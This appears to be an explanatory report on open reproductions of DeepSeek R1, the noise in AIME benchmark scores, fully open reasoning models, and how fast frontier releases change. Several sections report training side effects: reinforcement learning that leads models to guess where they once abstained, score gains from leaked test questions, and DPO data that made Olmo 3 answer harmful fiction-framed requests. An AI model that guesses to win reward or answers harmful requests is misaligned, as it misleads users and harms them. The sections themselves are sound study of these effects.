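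Training had penalized attempts cut off at the length limit even when their reasoning was sound. Ignoring those attempts helped, and so did a penalty that grows linearly with length, from zero at 16,384 tokens to a full point at 20,480.

With the usual clipping limit of 0.2, the model gets no credit for raising a token's probability from 1% to above 1.2% in one update. The limit has no effect on a token at 90%, because its cap would be 108%. Common tokens could therefore become nearly certain while rare ones stayed rare, and the model's attempts at some questions became almost identical. The team raised the upper limit to 0.28. DeepSeek used a much looser limit for R1 but did not report it in the first version of its paper.

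Weighting tokens equally corrects a side effect of GRPO's averaging. GRPO averages within each attempt first, so a token in a 10,000-token attempt counts a tenth as much as one in a 1,000-token attempt. As a result, GRPO penalizes long stretches of repetition or gibberish very little. The change added only one point, but the team says it made training more stable.

The largest gain came from replacing questions on which all 16 attempts had succeeded or all had failed. Under GRPO, the model learns nothing from such questions, and the ones it always gets right become more common as it improves. Since the team added the fixes in a fixed order, the table doesn't show what each would have contributed alone.

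*DAPO* gives no cost in dollars but reports half as many training steps as DeepSeek's run, which took more than 10,000. That makes roughly 5,000 steps. At 16 steps for every 8,192 attempts, the team trained on about 2.5 million attempts, each up to 20,480 tokens long, and generated others that it discarded. The team published its code and data, and its final score of 50% beat DeepSeek's 47%. But DeepSeek had already reached 72.6% with the same starting model by fine-tuning it on R1's outputs.

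Open-Reasoner-Zero followed the same approach, with a 32-billion-parameter model and smaller ones. Its 7-billion-parameter version did unusually well in the later reruns.

### Targets and dates

Most of the reproductions aimed at an easier target than R1. In the table below, an asterisk marks a score from the reruns by Hochlehnert and colleagues. For projects without an exact target, the table uses the nearest DeepSeek model. Different closed models came first on different tests in February and March 2025, so the last column lists the main candidates.

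| Reproduction | Date (2025) | Target | AIME 2024 (%) | Target's score (%) | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyZero | January | R1-Zero's self-correction | not tested | 77.9 | o1 |
| OpenThinker-7B | January | DeepSeek's distilled 7B | 30.5* | 52.3* | o1 |
| s1.1-7B | February | DeepSeek's distilled 7B | 19.0* | 52.3* | o1, o3-mini |
| DeepScaleR | February | o1-preview | 43.1 | 45 | o1, o3-mini |
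| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | February | R1-Zero | 19.7* | 77.9 | o1, o3-mini |
| Light-R1-32B | March | DeepSeek's distilled 32B | 73.0 | 72.6 | o1, o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| DAPO | 17 March | DeepSeek's reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-32B | 50 | 47 | o1, o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| SimpleRL-Zoo, the successor to SimpleRL-Reason | March | R1-Zero | 22.7* | 77.9 | o1, o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
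| OpenR1-Distill-7B | 26 May | DeepSeek's distilled 7B | 52.7 | 51.3 | o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro |

The projects that matched their targets either trained models on R1's outputs or, in DAPO's case, tried to match a side experiment. None of the projects that repeated R1-Zero's method came near R1-Zero's score, which is unsurprising because their models were much smaller.

Open-R1 shows how soon a finished reproduction might be overtaken. It matched DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model 126 days after that model's release. Two days later, on 28 May, DeepSeek released a new version of R1. VentureBeat's *DeepSeek R1 0528 arrives in powerful open source challenge to OpenAI o3* compared that version with o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rather than o1.

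In NVIDIA's *deepseek-r1-0528* (2025), the updated R1 scores much higher than the first version. Its score rose from 79.8% to 91.4% on AIME 2024, from 71.5% to 81.0% on the science test GPQA Diamond, and from 49.2% to 57.6% on the software-repair test SWE-bench Verified. Factual recall fell slightly. Both versions started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, so the gains came from training after pretraining, with more computation and better algorithms. DeepSeek announced the update in a few lines, and NVIDIA lists the training data as undisclosed.

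DeepSeek also used the new R1 to train an 8-billion-parameter model. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that this model scored 86.0% on AIME 2024, compared with the 52.7% that Open-R1 had just achieved with a model of about the same size. Much of that difference came from the starting model, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, which scored 76.0% before DeepSeek's training.

A year later, Open-R1's list of milestones still ended with the first of its three steps.

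Timing is one explanation for the gap. In *DeepSeek-r1-0528 Did Not Have a Moment*, thezvi argues that R1 appeared when developers were only starting to scale up reinforcement learning, so training was still cheap, and that within two weeks it was clear that American companies were still ahead. On this view, anyone trying to reproduce R1 was copying a method at its cheapest, just as the leading developers began spending much more on it.

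### Why a 30-question exam gives noisy scores

Many of these scores are less certain than they look. The reproductions usually combine each year's two 15-question AIME papers into one 30-question test, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 percentage points. Reasoning models' outputs are also partly random, so the same model can get a question right in one run and wrong in the next.

If a model has a probability p_i of solving question i, the standard deviation of its score on n questions is

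√(Σ p_i(1 − p_i)) / n.

Suppose a model always solves 3 of the 30 questions, never solves 18, and has a 60% chance of solving each of the other 9. Its average score is 28%, with a standard deviation of √(9 × 0.6 × 0.4) / 30, or 4.9 percentage points. The example is made up, but its results are close to what Hochlehnert and colleagues measured for DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter model, which averaged 28.7% with a standard deviation of 4.8 points.

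The difference between two single runs of such a model has a standard deviation of about 7 points, so a 7-point improvement could easily be luck. Choosing the best of several results makes this worse. If a team tests ten versions of a model once each, and none is better than the original, the best will still score about 35% on average.

Averaging ten runs reduces the error from this source to about 1.5 points. It doesn't reduce the error from the choice of questions. A model could be better on these 30 questions and no better on the next 30, so the 2025 exam is a useful check on results from 2024.

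Scores also depend on the test set-up. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that changing the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, could move scores by up to 15 points. Running the same model on different computer clusters moved AIME scores by up to 8 points. Even with 64 answers per question, Hugging Face measured a score of 63.0% for DeepSeek's own 70-billion-parameter distilled model, against the 70.0% DeepSeek had reported. Hugging Face thinks the number of answers per question explains such differences, because DeepSeek had not said how many it used on each test.

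### The reruns

Hochlehnert and colleagues tested all the models with the same software on the same type of chip. They ran each model ten times on each of three small maths tests (the two AIME exams and AMC) and three times on each of three larger tests. They chose the best sampling settings for each model, since a single temperature for all would have favoured some models.

They tested nine models that other groups had made by applying reinforcement learning to DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model. They concluded that only DeepScaleR improved significantly across the tests. Two of the nine came from a project whose main goal was to shorten answers, so their lack of improvement is not much of a failure.

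DeepScaleR averaged 37.0% on AIME 2024, 8.3 points above the original. The standard error of that difference is about 2.6 points, so chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain it. On AIME 2025, DeepScaleR was 8.0 points ahead. FastCuRL came close, with gains of 7.6 points on the 2024 exam and 4.7 on the 2025 exam. Hochlehnert and colleagues put FastCuRL among the models whose gains did not carry over to 2025, but this is a borderline case because each difference has a standard error of about 2 points.

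Reinforcement learning did more for models that had not already learned from R1. Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B improved most clearly, from 3.3% to 19.7% on AIME 2024 and from 0% to 15.7% on AIME 2025. It also beat Alibaba's fine-tuned version of the same base model on five of the six tests.

The results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B are harder to interpret. Oat-Zero raised its AIME 2024 score from 20.7% to 28.0%, and LIMR raised it to 30.7%, but neither made any real difference on AIME 2025. Hochlehnert and colleagues see this as overfitting, meaning that the models improved on the familiar test without getting better at maths in general. But the original model scored only 8.7% on AIME 2025, so there was already a gap between the two years before either project began.

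Fine-tuning on R1's outputs held up best. OpenThinker2, a later version of OpenThinker with 7 billion parameters, scored 53.0% and 41.0% on the two exams, about the same as DeepSeek's own model. But it scored 81.6% on MATH-500, which its developers had not included in their announcement, while the first OpenThinker scored 88.3%.

### Unequal budgets, guessing and leaked questions

*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, September 2025) described three ways in which reports exaggerated the benefits of RLVR.

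A reproduction can overstate its gains by giving the trained model more attempts than the original. Researchers often report pass@k, the share of questions a model solves in at least one of k attempts. A model with a 20% chance of solving a question has a 97% chance of solving it at least once in 16 tries. If a report compares this score with the original model's score on a single try, most of the apparent gain may come from the extra tries. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) still warned in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* that scores are hard to compare when a paper doesn't say how it obtained them.

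Tu and colleagues retested several models, averaging the scores from 32 single attempts at each question. The table compares their AIME results with the published scores and those from the earlier reruns.

| Model | AIME 2024, as published (%) | Hochlehnert and colleagues (%) | Tu and colleagues (%) | AIME 2025, rerun (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B | 28.9 | 28.7 | – | 22.3 |
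| Open-RS3 | 46.7 | 29.7 | 30.9 | 24.7 |
| STILL-3 | 39.3 | 34.7 | 31.5 | 24.0 |
| DeepScaleR | 43.1 | 37.0 | 38.5 | 30.3 |
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning 1.5B | 48.1 | – | 45.6 | 33.9 |
| DAPO, 32B | 50.0 | – | 51.6 | – |

For the three models that both groups tested, the reruns agree to within about 3 points. Open-RS3's published advantage nearly disappears. Its original score of 46.7% matches a single run with 14 correct answers, but by Hochlehnert and colleagues' measurements such a run would be extremely lucky, so the original test probably differed in other ways too. DeepScaleR keeps more than half of its gain, and the reruns fully reproduce DAPO's score.

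Another problem is that rewarding correct answers encourages models to guess, because a wrong answer scores no lower than no answer. Tu and colleagues gave models factual questions and measured how many each model attempted and how accurate it was on those that all the compared models had attempted. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492 questions unanswered. A version trained with reinforcement learning left only 63 unanswered, but its accuracy on the shared questions was 17.1%, against 17.4% before. DeepSeek-R1 also left fewer questions unanswered than DeepSeek-V3 (81 against 480), but its accuracy on the shared questions was higher, at 34.6% against 27.5%. Guessing also has causes other than reinforcement learning, since DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter model, which was trained without it, left only 76 questions unanswered.

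The third problem is that models may have seen the test questions during pretraining. Tu and colleagues gave models the first 80% of each question and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 58% of the MATH-500 questions but none from AIME 2025, which took place after the model's release. A Llama 3 model correctly answered 2.8% and 0%. AIME questions are also harder, so the two tests are not quite comparable. But a model can't normally solve a problem with a fifth of it missing, so the 58% is hard to explain unless the model had memorized the questions to some extent.

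### Learning from random rewards

In 2025, Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math improved substantially in RLVR even when the rewards were random or wrong, according to *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026).

This should not happen if the model is learning from its successes. If a coin toss decides whether each attempt earns a reward, right and wrong attempts earn the same reward on average, so the rewards contain no information about mathematics. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) describes tests of coin-toss rewards and of two schemes that reward wrong answers. One rewards every incorrect answer and no correct one, and the other rewards a wrong answer that the model gives most often.

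Its explanation is contamination. If a model has memorised many of the test problems, almost any training that makes it rely more on memory could raise the score. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* likewise treats questions that the model gets right only after the training as probably leaked, and looks for the parts of the network that retrieve the memorised answers.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points to the training algorithm rather than contamination. The researchers believe contamination can't explain their results because they used datasets that aren't among the listed training sources for Qwen2.5-Math. They argue that under random rewards, clipping mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are. The DAPO example suggests how this could work. Clipping treats common and rare choices differently, so random increases and decreases in their probabilities need not cancel out. If the net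 effect made the model stick more closely to its usual approach, and that approach was usually right, its score would rise even though it had learned no mathematics.

Neither explanation implies that rewards never matter. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B started at 4.8% on MATH-500. With correct rewards it reached 75.9%, and with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions it still reached 72.0%. At 50%, where the rewards no longer carried any information, it learned nothing. A simple calculation predicts this pattern. If a checker wrongly accepts a share ρ⁺ of the wrong answers and wrongly rejects a share ρ⁻ of the correct ones, the useful signal shrinks to

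J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

of its full strength. Reversing 40% of the rewards leaves a fifth of the signal, and reversing half leaves none. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% of the rewards reversed, where the formula predicts only slower learning, so some starting models are much more fragile than others.

Many of the small reproductions used Qwen models, which makes their results hard to interpret. Without a comparison run using random rewards, an improvement in Qwen2.5-Math after RLVR is not good evidence that the model learned anything from the rewards.

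### Reinforcement learning under better controls

Tu and colleagues call RLVR effective in fields where a program can check the answers, but they regard claims of better reasoning as provisional until researchers have matched the number of attempts, measured guessing and checked for leaked questions.

Their own table includes a gain that held up. Researchers at NVIDIA made Nemotron-Research-Reasoning by training DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model for much longer than most reproductions had. It scored 45.6% on AIME 2024 and 33.9% on AIME 2025 in the reruns, while the distilled model had scored 28.7% and 22.3% in Hochlehnert and colleagues' tests. Two different groups ran these tests, but the gains on both exams are much larger than the differences between the groups' results for other models. The disappointing results from several of the smaller projects may therefore be due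 more to short training runs than to the method.

With one attempt at each AIME 2024 question, DeepScaleR scored 9.0 points higher than the model it started from, but with ten attempts it was only 0.2 points ahead. It had mostly become more reliable on questions that the original could already solve in ten tries. On AIME 2025 it kept a 2.2-point lead at ten attempts. Fine-tuning s1.1-7B on R1's solutions raised its AIME 2024 score by 5.7 points at one attempt and 13.5 at ten, so it could now solve questions that had been beyond it. NVIDIA's researchers report that their long training also led to solutions that the original model did not find however often they sampled it. A short, cheap run will probably follow the DeepScaleR pattern.

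### What outlasted the scores

By the end of May 2025, there was no longer a reason to choose Open-R1's 7-billion-parameter model or DeepScaleR for their scores. The technical lessons from the reproductions remained useful for longer. When Tu and colleagues described typical RLVR practice that September, they listed DAPO's method of updating a model alongside PPO and GRPO. A developer who started with the DAPO team's published code could skip the trial and error behind the 20-point improvement from plain GRPO to the final version.

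Several projects also gave similar advice about data. *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* sorted problems by how often models of different sizes solved them, then trained the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model on each group. The model learned most from problems it solved only sometimes. On very hard problems, it mostly failed every attempt and so had no successes to compare the failures with, which is the same waste that DAPO's largest fix removes.

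The reruns support training a small model on a stronger model's solutions and then adding reinforcement learning, as DeepScaleR had done. They also set a minimum testing standard for later projects of at least ten runs on an exam as short as AIME.

An overtaken model could still be a useful tool. Light-R1 started with a million maths problems and used DeepScaleR, a small model, to find the hard ones. It kept about 76,000 that DeepScaleR usually got wrong, and used R1 to generate solutions only for those.

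## November 2025 to December 2026: projects that publish everything

The R1 reproductions all started from a model that a company had pretrained on undisclosed text. With a fully open model, anyone with enough chips can repeat the whole process from raw text. A few nonprofit and university groups released such models, or large parts of the recipe for one, between November 2025 and December 2026.

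### Olmo 3

Ai2 released Olmo 3 Think 32B on 20 November 2025. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes six stages of training, three for the base model and three for reasoning.

The team first pretrained a 32-billion-parameter network on 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other text. A shorter stage called midtraining used 100 billion tokens of higher-quality text with many maths and programming problems. The team ran this stage twice in parallel and merged the resulting models. It then trained the merged model on 100 billion more tokens, including many long documents, to raise the amount of text it can handle at once from about 8,000 tokens to 65,000.

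To turn the base model into a reasoning model, the team fine-tuned it on synthetic solutions with long chains of reasoning, then used direct preference optimization (DPO), and finished with RLVR. DPO learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked as better than the other. In its standard form, it minimises

−log σ(β [log(π(y⁺ | q) / π_ref(y⁺ | q)) − log(π(y⁻ | q) / π_ref(y⁻ | q))]),

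where y⁺ is the better response, y⁻ the worse one, π_ref the model before this stage, β a constant, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). This quantity falls when the better response gains probability relative to the worse one. The model therefore learns whatever separates the two responses, including differences that nobody meant to teach.

All this took about 56 days on 1,024 H100 chips, or $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. The base model took about 47 of those days. The total excludes the experiments on smaller models that the team used to work out the recipe.

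The team then continued its best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 chips, which would cost about $226,000 at the same price. It released the result, Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, on 12 December. The table gives that version's scores on Ai2's test suite, in per cent.

| Test | Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | Qwen 3 32B | Qwen 3 VL 32B Thinking | DeepSeek's distilled 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 80.6 | 80.8 | 86.3 | 70.3 |
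| AIME 2025 (maths) | 78.1 | 70.9 | 78.8 | 56.3 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 80.1 | 88.3 | 96.1 | 69.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v3 (programming) | 83.3 | 90.2 | 84.8 | 79.5 |
| GPQA (science) | 57.5 | 67.3 | 67.4 | 61.8 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 68.1 | 37.3 | 55.1 | 23.8 |

Alibaba released Qwen 3 32B about seven months before Ai2 released the first Olmo 3 Think. The two models are about the same size, but Olmo was trained on about a sixth as many tokens, so its pretraining needed about a sixth of the computation. Ai2's announcement, *Olmo 3*, reports that the extra training in December added at least 5 points on AIME and 20 on IFBench. The November model must therefore have scored about 73% on AIME 2025, close to Qwen 3 32B, and less than 50% on IFBench.

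Olmo therefore trailed Qwen 3 32B by about seven months in competition maths, and by longer in logic, programming and science, where even the December version had not caught up. Alibaba's newer Qwen 3 VL 32B also beat Olmo 3.1 on everything in the table except instruction following, though its lead on AIME 2025 is too small to mean much. But in maths, Olmo 3.1 clearly outscored DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter model, which had been a target for several of the R1 reproductions.

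The release also included Olmo 3 RL-Zero, a set of 7-billion-parameter models that address the problem of leaked test questions in Qwen's training data. Ettinger and colleagues made them by applying reinforcement learning directly to their own base model, and removed overlaps between the reinforcement learning problems and the earlier training data. The midtraining data deliberately included some reasoning traces, so researchers can't use these models to test whether self-correction would appear in a model that had never seen any. They can, however, find those traces in the published data and train again without them.

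### OpenThoughts-Agent

By 2026, developers were concentrating on agents, which are models that carry out a task on a computer over many steps. Little of the data needed to train them was public. Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues point out in *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) that DeepSeek's paper on its V4 model is more than 50 pages long but covers the training data in two paragraphs.

Their project published 100,000 training examples in June 2026, along with the software for producing them and the models trained on them. The researchers started from Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, whose pretraining data is secret, rather than building a model from scratch. Each example records how another open-weight model, GLM-4.7, worked through a task.

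They chose their recipe by changing one thing at a time and testing each change by fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 examples. Each run took 160 chip-hours, so a hundred of them needed about 1% of the chip time that went into Olmo 3 Think 32B. The source of the tasks mattered most. Models trained on the best of 95 sources solved 32% of a 100-task sample of SWE-bench Verified, while those trained on the lowest-ranked source solved none.

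A less expected result was that the strongest teacher didn't produce the best student. GPT-5.3-Codex was the strongest of the five teachers they tried, but its student averaged 11.9% on three tests, compared with 18.2% for GLM-4.7's student. A teacher's ability may still limit its student, as Zeng and colleagues had argued.

The final 32-billion-parameter model averaged 44.8% on seven tests of agents, compared with 40.9% for NVIDIA's Nemotron-Terminal-32B, the best earlier model with open data, and 22.8% for Qwen3-32B itself. It led NVIDIA's model by 12 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 17 on a test of calling software tools, but trailed it by 15 on medical tasks.

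### Snowball and the lag of fully open models

Marin, an open project that now belongs to the nonprofit Open Athena, trains its models from scratch. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) announced Marin's reasoning model Snowball on 29 October. Snowball has 67 billion parameters, about 2 billion of them active for each token, and was trained on 10 trillion tokens. A common estimate of training computation is six operations per active parameter per token, which gives 1.2 × 10²³ for Snowball, about a ninth of the figure for Olmo 3 32B.

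Feuer rates Snowball as level with GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight models, and "nine to fifteen months behind" the best open-weight models of similar size. Interconnects' *gpt-oss* lists the two GPT-OSS models at 21 billion and about 120 billion parameters, so Snowball's total size is between theirs, though it has fewer active parameters than either.

To compare the models, Marin ranked them on each test in its evaluation policy and averaged the ranks. Snowball's mean rank was 8.13 and GPT-OSS's was 8.93, where lower is better. A standard method, the Nemenyi test, treats two models as different only if their mean ranks are further apart than

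CD = q √(k(k + 1) / (6N)),

where k is the number of models, N is the number of tests, and q is a constant that depends on k and the chosen level of confidence. For Marin's comparison, this critical difference was 4.14. The gap of 0.80 is far smaller, so the tests could not separate Snowball from GPT-OSS. They also couldn't separate it from any model up to four places better or worse, which makes "GPT-OSS level" a loose description. Four times as many tests would halve the critical difference.

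The lag in months then comes from release dates. The upper figure of fifteen months is based on GPT-OSS, which OpenAI released in the summer of 2025, according to VentureBeat. The lower figure of nine months would correspond to a model from about January 2026, and the uncertainty in the ranks is wide enough to allow that.

Feuer also describes a comparison, adjusted for training computation, in which Snowball came first. Its mean adjusted rank was 5.18, against 8.29 for the smaller GPT-OSS model, but its lead over the second-placed model was not statistically significant. Feuer calls the science behind this adjustment immature.

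Snowball's lag behind closed models can be soundly estimated by placing it on a scale that includes them and finding when the first closed model reached its score. Adding Snowball's nine to fifteen months to the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones is not a sound method. Epoch AI's average for that lag was four to six months in early 2026, which would make the sum 13 to 21 months. But that average is for the best open-weight models of any size, some of them many times larger than Snowball, so the sum leaves out the gap by which small open-weight models usually trail large ones. The two figures also come from different tests and different levels of ability, both of which affect the lag.

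### Tasks, software and chips

Public tasks for reinforcement learning are scarcer than public text for pretraining. In *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining*, Held (2026) describes how Marin assembled 152 open datasets totaling 25 trillion tokens, then removed about 2 trillion as duplicates. Hall (2026), in *There is no posttraining data commons*, explains why few reinforcement learning tasks are public. A usable task has to preserve the situation in which the work happens, the goal, the tools, and a way to grade the result, and people rarely record all of these outside software development.

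Even there, most of the raw material is unusable. Hall traces what happened to the roughly 90,000 proposed code changes from which researchers built the test SWE-bench:

| Step | Remaining |
|---|---|
| Proposed changes from 12 Python projects | about 90,000 |
| Accepted, linked to a reported problem, and with a changed test | 11,407 |
| Could still be run and graded | 2,294 |

OpenAI later had programmers review 1,699 of the 2,294 tasks. They flagged more than two-thirds as flawed, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. A later audit found that about a sixth of the 500 were also broken. If the rest of SWE-bench is similar, only about one in 160 of the original changes yields a sound task.

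Reinforcement learning software is a second obstacle. Feuer describes the open-source tools as immature compared with those inside the leading companies, so Marin built its own system on top of two open-source ones. The team trained more than 100 versions of Snowball, and the released model descends from a chain of 14, most of which got worse on at least some tests. Ai2 spent about five days on the final reinforcement learning runs for its November model and lost at least one of those days to instability. Ettinger and colleagues say that the theory of this stage is less developed than that of pretraining, so they had to run each part several times to find good settings.

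All these groups were also short of computing power or staff. Raoof and colleagues tried reinforcement learning only on an 8-billion-parameter model because they could not afford a larger one. It raised the score of a model already trained on examples from 24% to 36% on the SWE-bench sample, but did not usefully improve the original Qwen3-8B, which could solve hardly any of the tasks. Whether the same recipe would work at 32 billion parameters is unknown.

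Marin's team was down to one full-time research engineer in the summer of 2025 (Google Open Source Blog, *Training Marin 32B*, 2025), but had grown to ten full-time staff by September 2026 (Hall, *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, 2026). Its next model has 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, and finished pretraining on 5 November after 18 trillion tokens (Dial, *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*, 2026). By the same estimate as before, that took about 20 times as much computation as Snowball and twice as much as Olmo 3. But the run relied on computing donated by the Jen-Hsun and Lori Huang Foundation (Open Athena, *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched*, 2026), and pretraining alone doesn't produce a reasoning model.

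Nathan Lambert, a co-author of the Olmo 3 paper who now runs the nonprofit Trillium Labs, thinks money is becoming a bigger barrier. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026), he compares this to pretraining at the start of 2023, when the cost was pushing most researchers out, but he thinks the problem can be solved with enough funding and commitment.

### Ai2 after Olmo 3

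Claims in June 2026 that Ai2 had ended its series of Olmo models trained from scratch were wrong, or at least premature. *Introducing Olmo-core 3* (Wiggers, 2026), published on 1 October, presented new training software for models of up to about a trillion parameters and called it one of the main systems behind "the next generation of Olmo". On 30 November, Ai2 released five more base models, ranging from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* describes them as fully open.

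Ai2 has not replaced its largest reasoning model, Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, which was a year old by early December 2026. At that time, Ai2's *Molmo3* page on Hugging Face listed collections for Olmicro and Olmo Hybrid, but none for Olmo 4.

Olmicro was the first of four releases that week, followed by a research agent, a web-browsing agent, and Molmo 3, a family of models that interpret images and video. The research agent is the most relevant to the shortage of tasks. Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2* describes a 4-billion-parameter model that learned to search and summarise by reinforcement learning, without distillation. Ai2 stored web pages in advance and generated questions and grading criteria from them, so the model could practise on a local copy instead of the live web. Search fees fell from $4,548 to $17.52, and the average search wait per attempt fell from 186 seconds to 0.8.

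The agent beat the strongest earlier open agent by an average of 9.7 points on ten tests, and Ai2 published the simulated environments as well as the model. Simulating environments is a cheap way to make reinforcement learning tasks, at least for research questions that a fixed collection of documents can answer.

### A study that needed the training data

These projects can be useful to science without having the best scores. In September 2026, Ai2 described a study by Goodfire, a company that researches how models work internally. Goodfire wanted to predict what a model would learn from a set of preference pairs before the full training run, and to trace unwanted behaviour to its source.

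Goodfire used Olmo 3 and the preference pairs from the model's DPO stage. That stage had improved Olmo's general abilities but also made it more willing to answer harmful requests, such as requests for dangerous instructions framed as fiction. Goodfire traced part of the change to pairs in which the preferred response went along with a harmful request and the rejected one discouraged an answer. It then altered the data and tested whether this reduced the problem while keeping the other gains. It also found changes that nobody would have thought to test for, including a greater willingness to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish.

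With only the final weights, Goodfire could have found that Olmo answered some harmful requests, but not which training examples had taught it to. Leon Bergen of Goodfire said that the team could change one component and measure the effect against Ai2's official checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different stages. A closed company's data may not have the same faults as Ai2's, so Goodfire's method is more likely than its findings to apply there.

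A model that is a year behind can still be useful for work like this if its training resembles current practice. But fully open models eventually become outdated for research too. Ai2 gives this as a reason for making Olmicro. Many researchers had been using Pythia, an open set of models from 2023, to study how models learn, and language models have changed substantially since then.

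## September 2024 to December 2026: how often the best model changes

Anyone trying to reproduce the best model faces a new target every few days or every few months, depending on the measure. In 2025, ten large developers together released a language model every 4.3 days on average. By mid-2026, the busiest of them was releasing about six flagship models a year. A new model took first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index about every seven weeks.

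### All releases

Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026) has the largest count, with 223 language models from ten developers, the latest from 31 July 2026. The company's software compiled the page from public trackers.

| Year | Releases | Average gap (days) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 21 | 17.4 |
| 2024 | 55 | 6.6 |
| 2025 | 84 | 4.3 |
| 2026, to 31 July | 55 | 3.9 |

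At the same pace, 2026 would end with about 94 releases, 12% more than in 2025. The increase the year before was 53%, so growth in this series has slowed a lot.

A small, cheap model counts the same as a flagship. On 9 July 2026, for example, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in three versions called Sol, Terra and Luna. A company can therefore add to the total without improving its best model. Keenable also warns that the automatic extraction may contain errors.

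### Flagship releases per company

SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) tries to count only major releases, from the start of 2023 to June 2026.

| Company | Flagship releases | Rate over the last four quarters (per year) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 13 | 6 |
| OpenAI | 11 | 5 |
| Google | 8 | 4 |
| Meta | 7 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 5 | 2 |

By this count, Anthropic's yearly rate roughly tripled over the period and OpenAI's more than doubled. Google's was flat through 2025 and then rose sharply in the second quarter of 2026.

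These figures depend on many judgement calls about which models to count. SwiftAlerts leaves out "point releases and minor checkpoints" but counts GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Epoch AI's table lists 17 OpenAI models and 9 Anthropic models for the year before the chart came out. The count of zero for Meta omits Muse Spark, released in April 2026, which scored about as well on the ECI as Google's Gemini 3 Pro had five months earlier.

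Version numbers are also an unreliable guide, because counting them can include small improvements and miss larger ones. Google released three versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro between March and June 2025 without changing the number, and the third scored 2.8 ECI points more than the second. Anthropic went from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 in six months, but Opus 4.7 scored only one point more than 4.6.

### Record-setting releases

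Counting records requires less judgement, because a model sets a record only if it beats every earlier model on the chosen scale. The next table applies this rule to the ECI scores that Epoch AI downloaded on 1 September 2026.

| Record-setting model | Release date | Days since last record | ECI | Points added | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | – | 136.6 | – | 133.0–138.0 |
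| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 96 | 142.7 | 6.0 | 140.9–143.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 March 2025 | 104 | 144.6 | 2.0 | 142.6–147.3 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 16 | 147.1 | 2.4 | 145.3–148.5 |
| o3-pro | 10 June 2025 | 55 | 147.5 | 0.5 | 146.0–151.3 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 58 | 150.0 | 2.5 | none (fixes the scale) |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 61 | 150.3 | 0.3 | 148.9–152.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 42 | 153.1 | 2.8 | 151.3–155.1 |
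| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 23 | 155.1 | 2.0 | 153.0–157.2 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 56 | 156.2 | 1.2 | 153.7–159.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 28 | 158.6 | 2.3 | 156.1–161.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 49 | 161.7 | 3.2 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 47 | 162.5 | 0.8 | 159.3–165.8 |

The median gap between the 13 records is 52 days. The first six gaps average 65 days and the last six average 41. GPT-4 held first place for about a year after March 2023, and Epoch AI notes that no model has led for as long since. o1 had the second-longest lead, at 104 days.

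OpenAI set 10 of the 13 records, usually by overtaking one of its own models. The leading company changed only five times in those 21 months, so for a customer choosing a supplier, the lead was much more stable than the list of records suggests.

Each new record raised the top ECI score by an average of 2.2 points. According to Epoch AI, 5 points corresponded to about a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched. By that rough conversion, the average record equaled a bit less than half a doubling.

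Most of the steps are small compared with the error ranges, and only o1's range lies entirely above that of the model before it. Models with overlapping ranges can still differ in quality, but o3-pro, GPT-5 Pro and Claude Fable 5 each added less than one point, and each may not have been a real improvement on the previous leader. If a record had to add at least one point, 10 would remain, with a median gap of 56 days.

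Small changes in scores can reverse a narrow lead, as happened with Fable 5. In June, Epoch AI announced that Fable 5 had beaten GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 points to 160, which ProPakistani reported as Anthropic's first lead since Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. In the data behind another of Epoch AI's analyses, GPT-5.5 Pro is ahead by 161.3 to 161.0. By September the scores had changed again, and Fable 5 was ahead.

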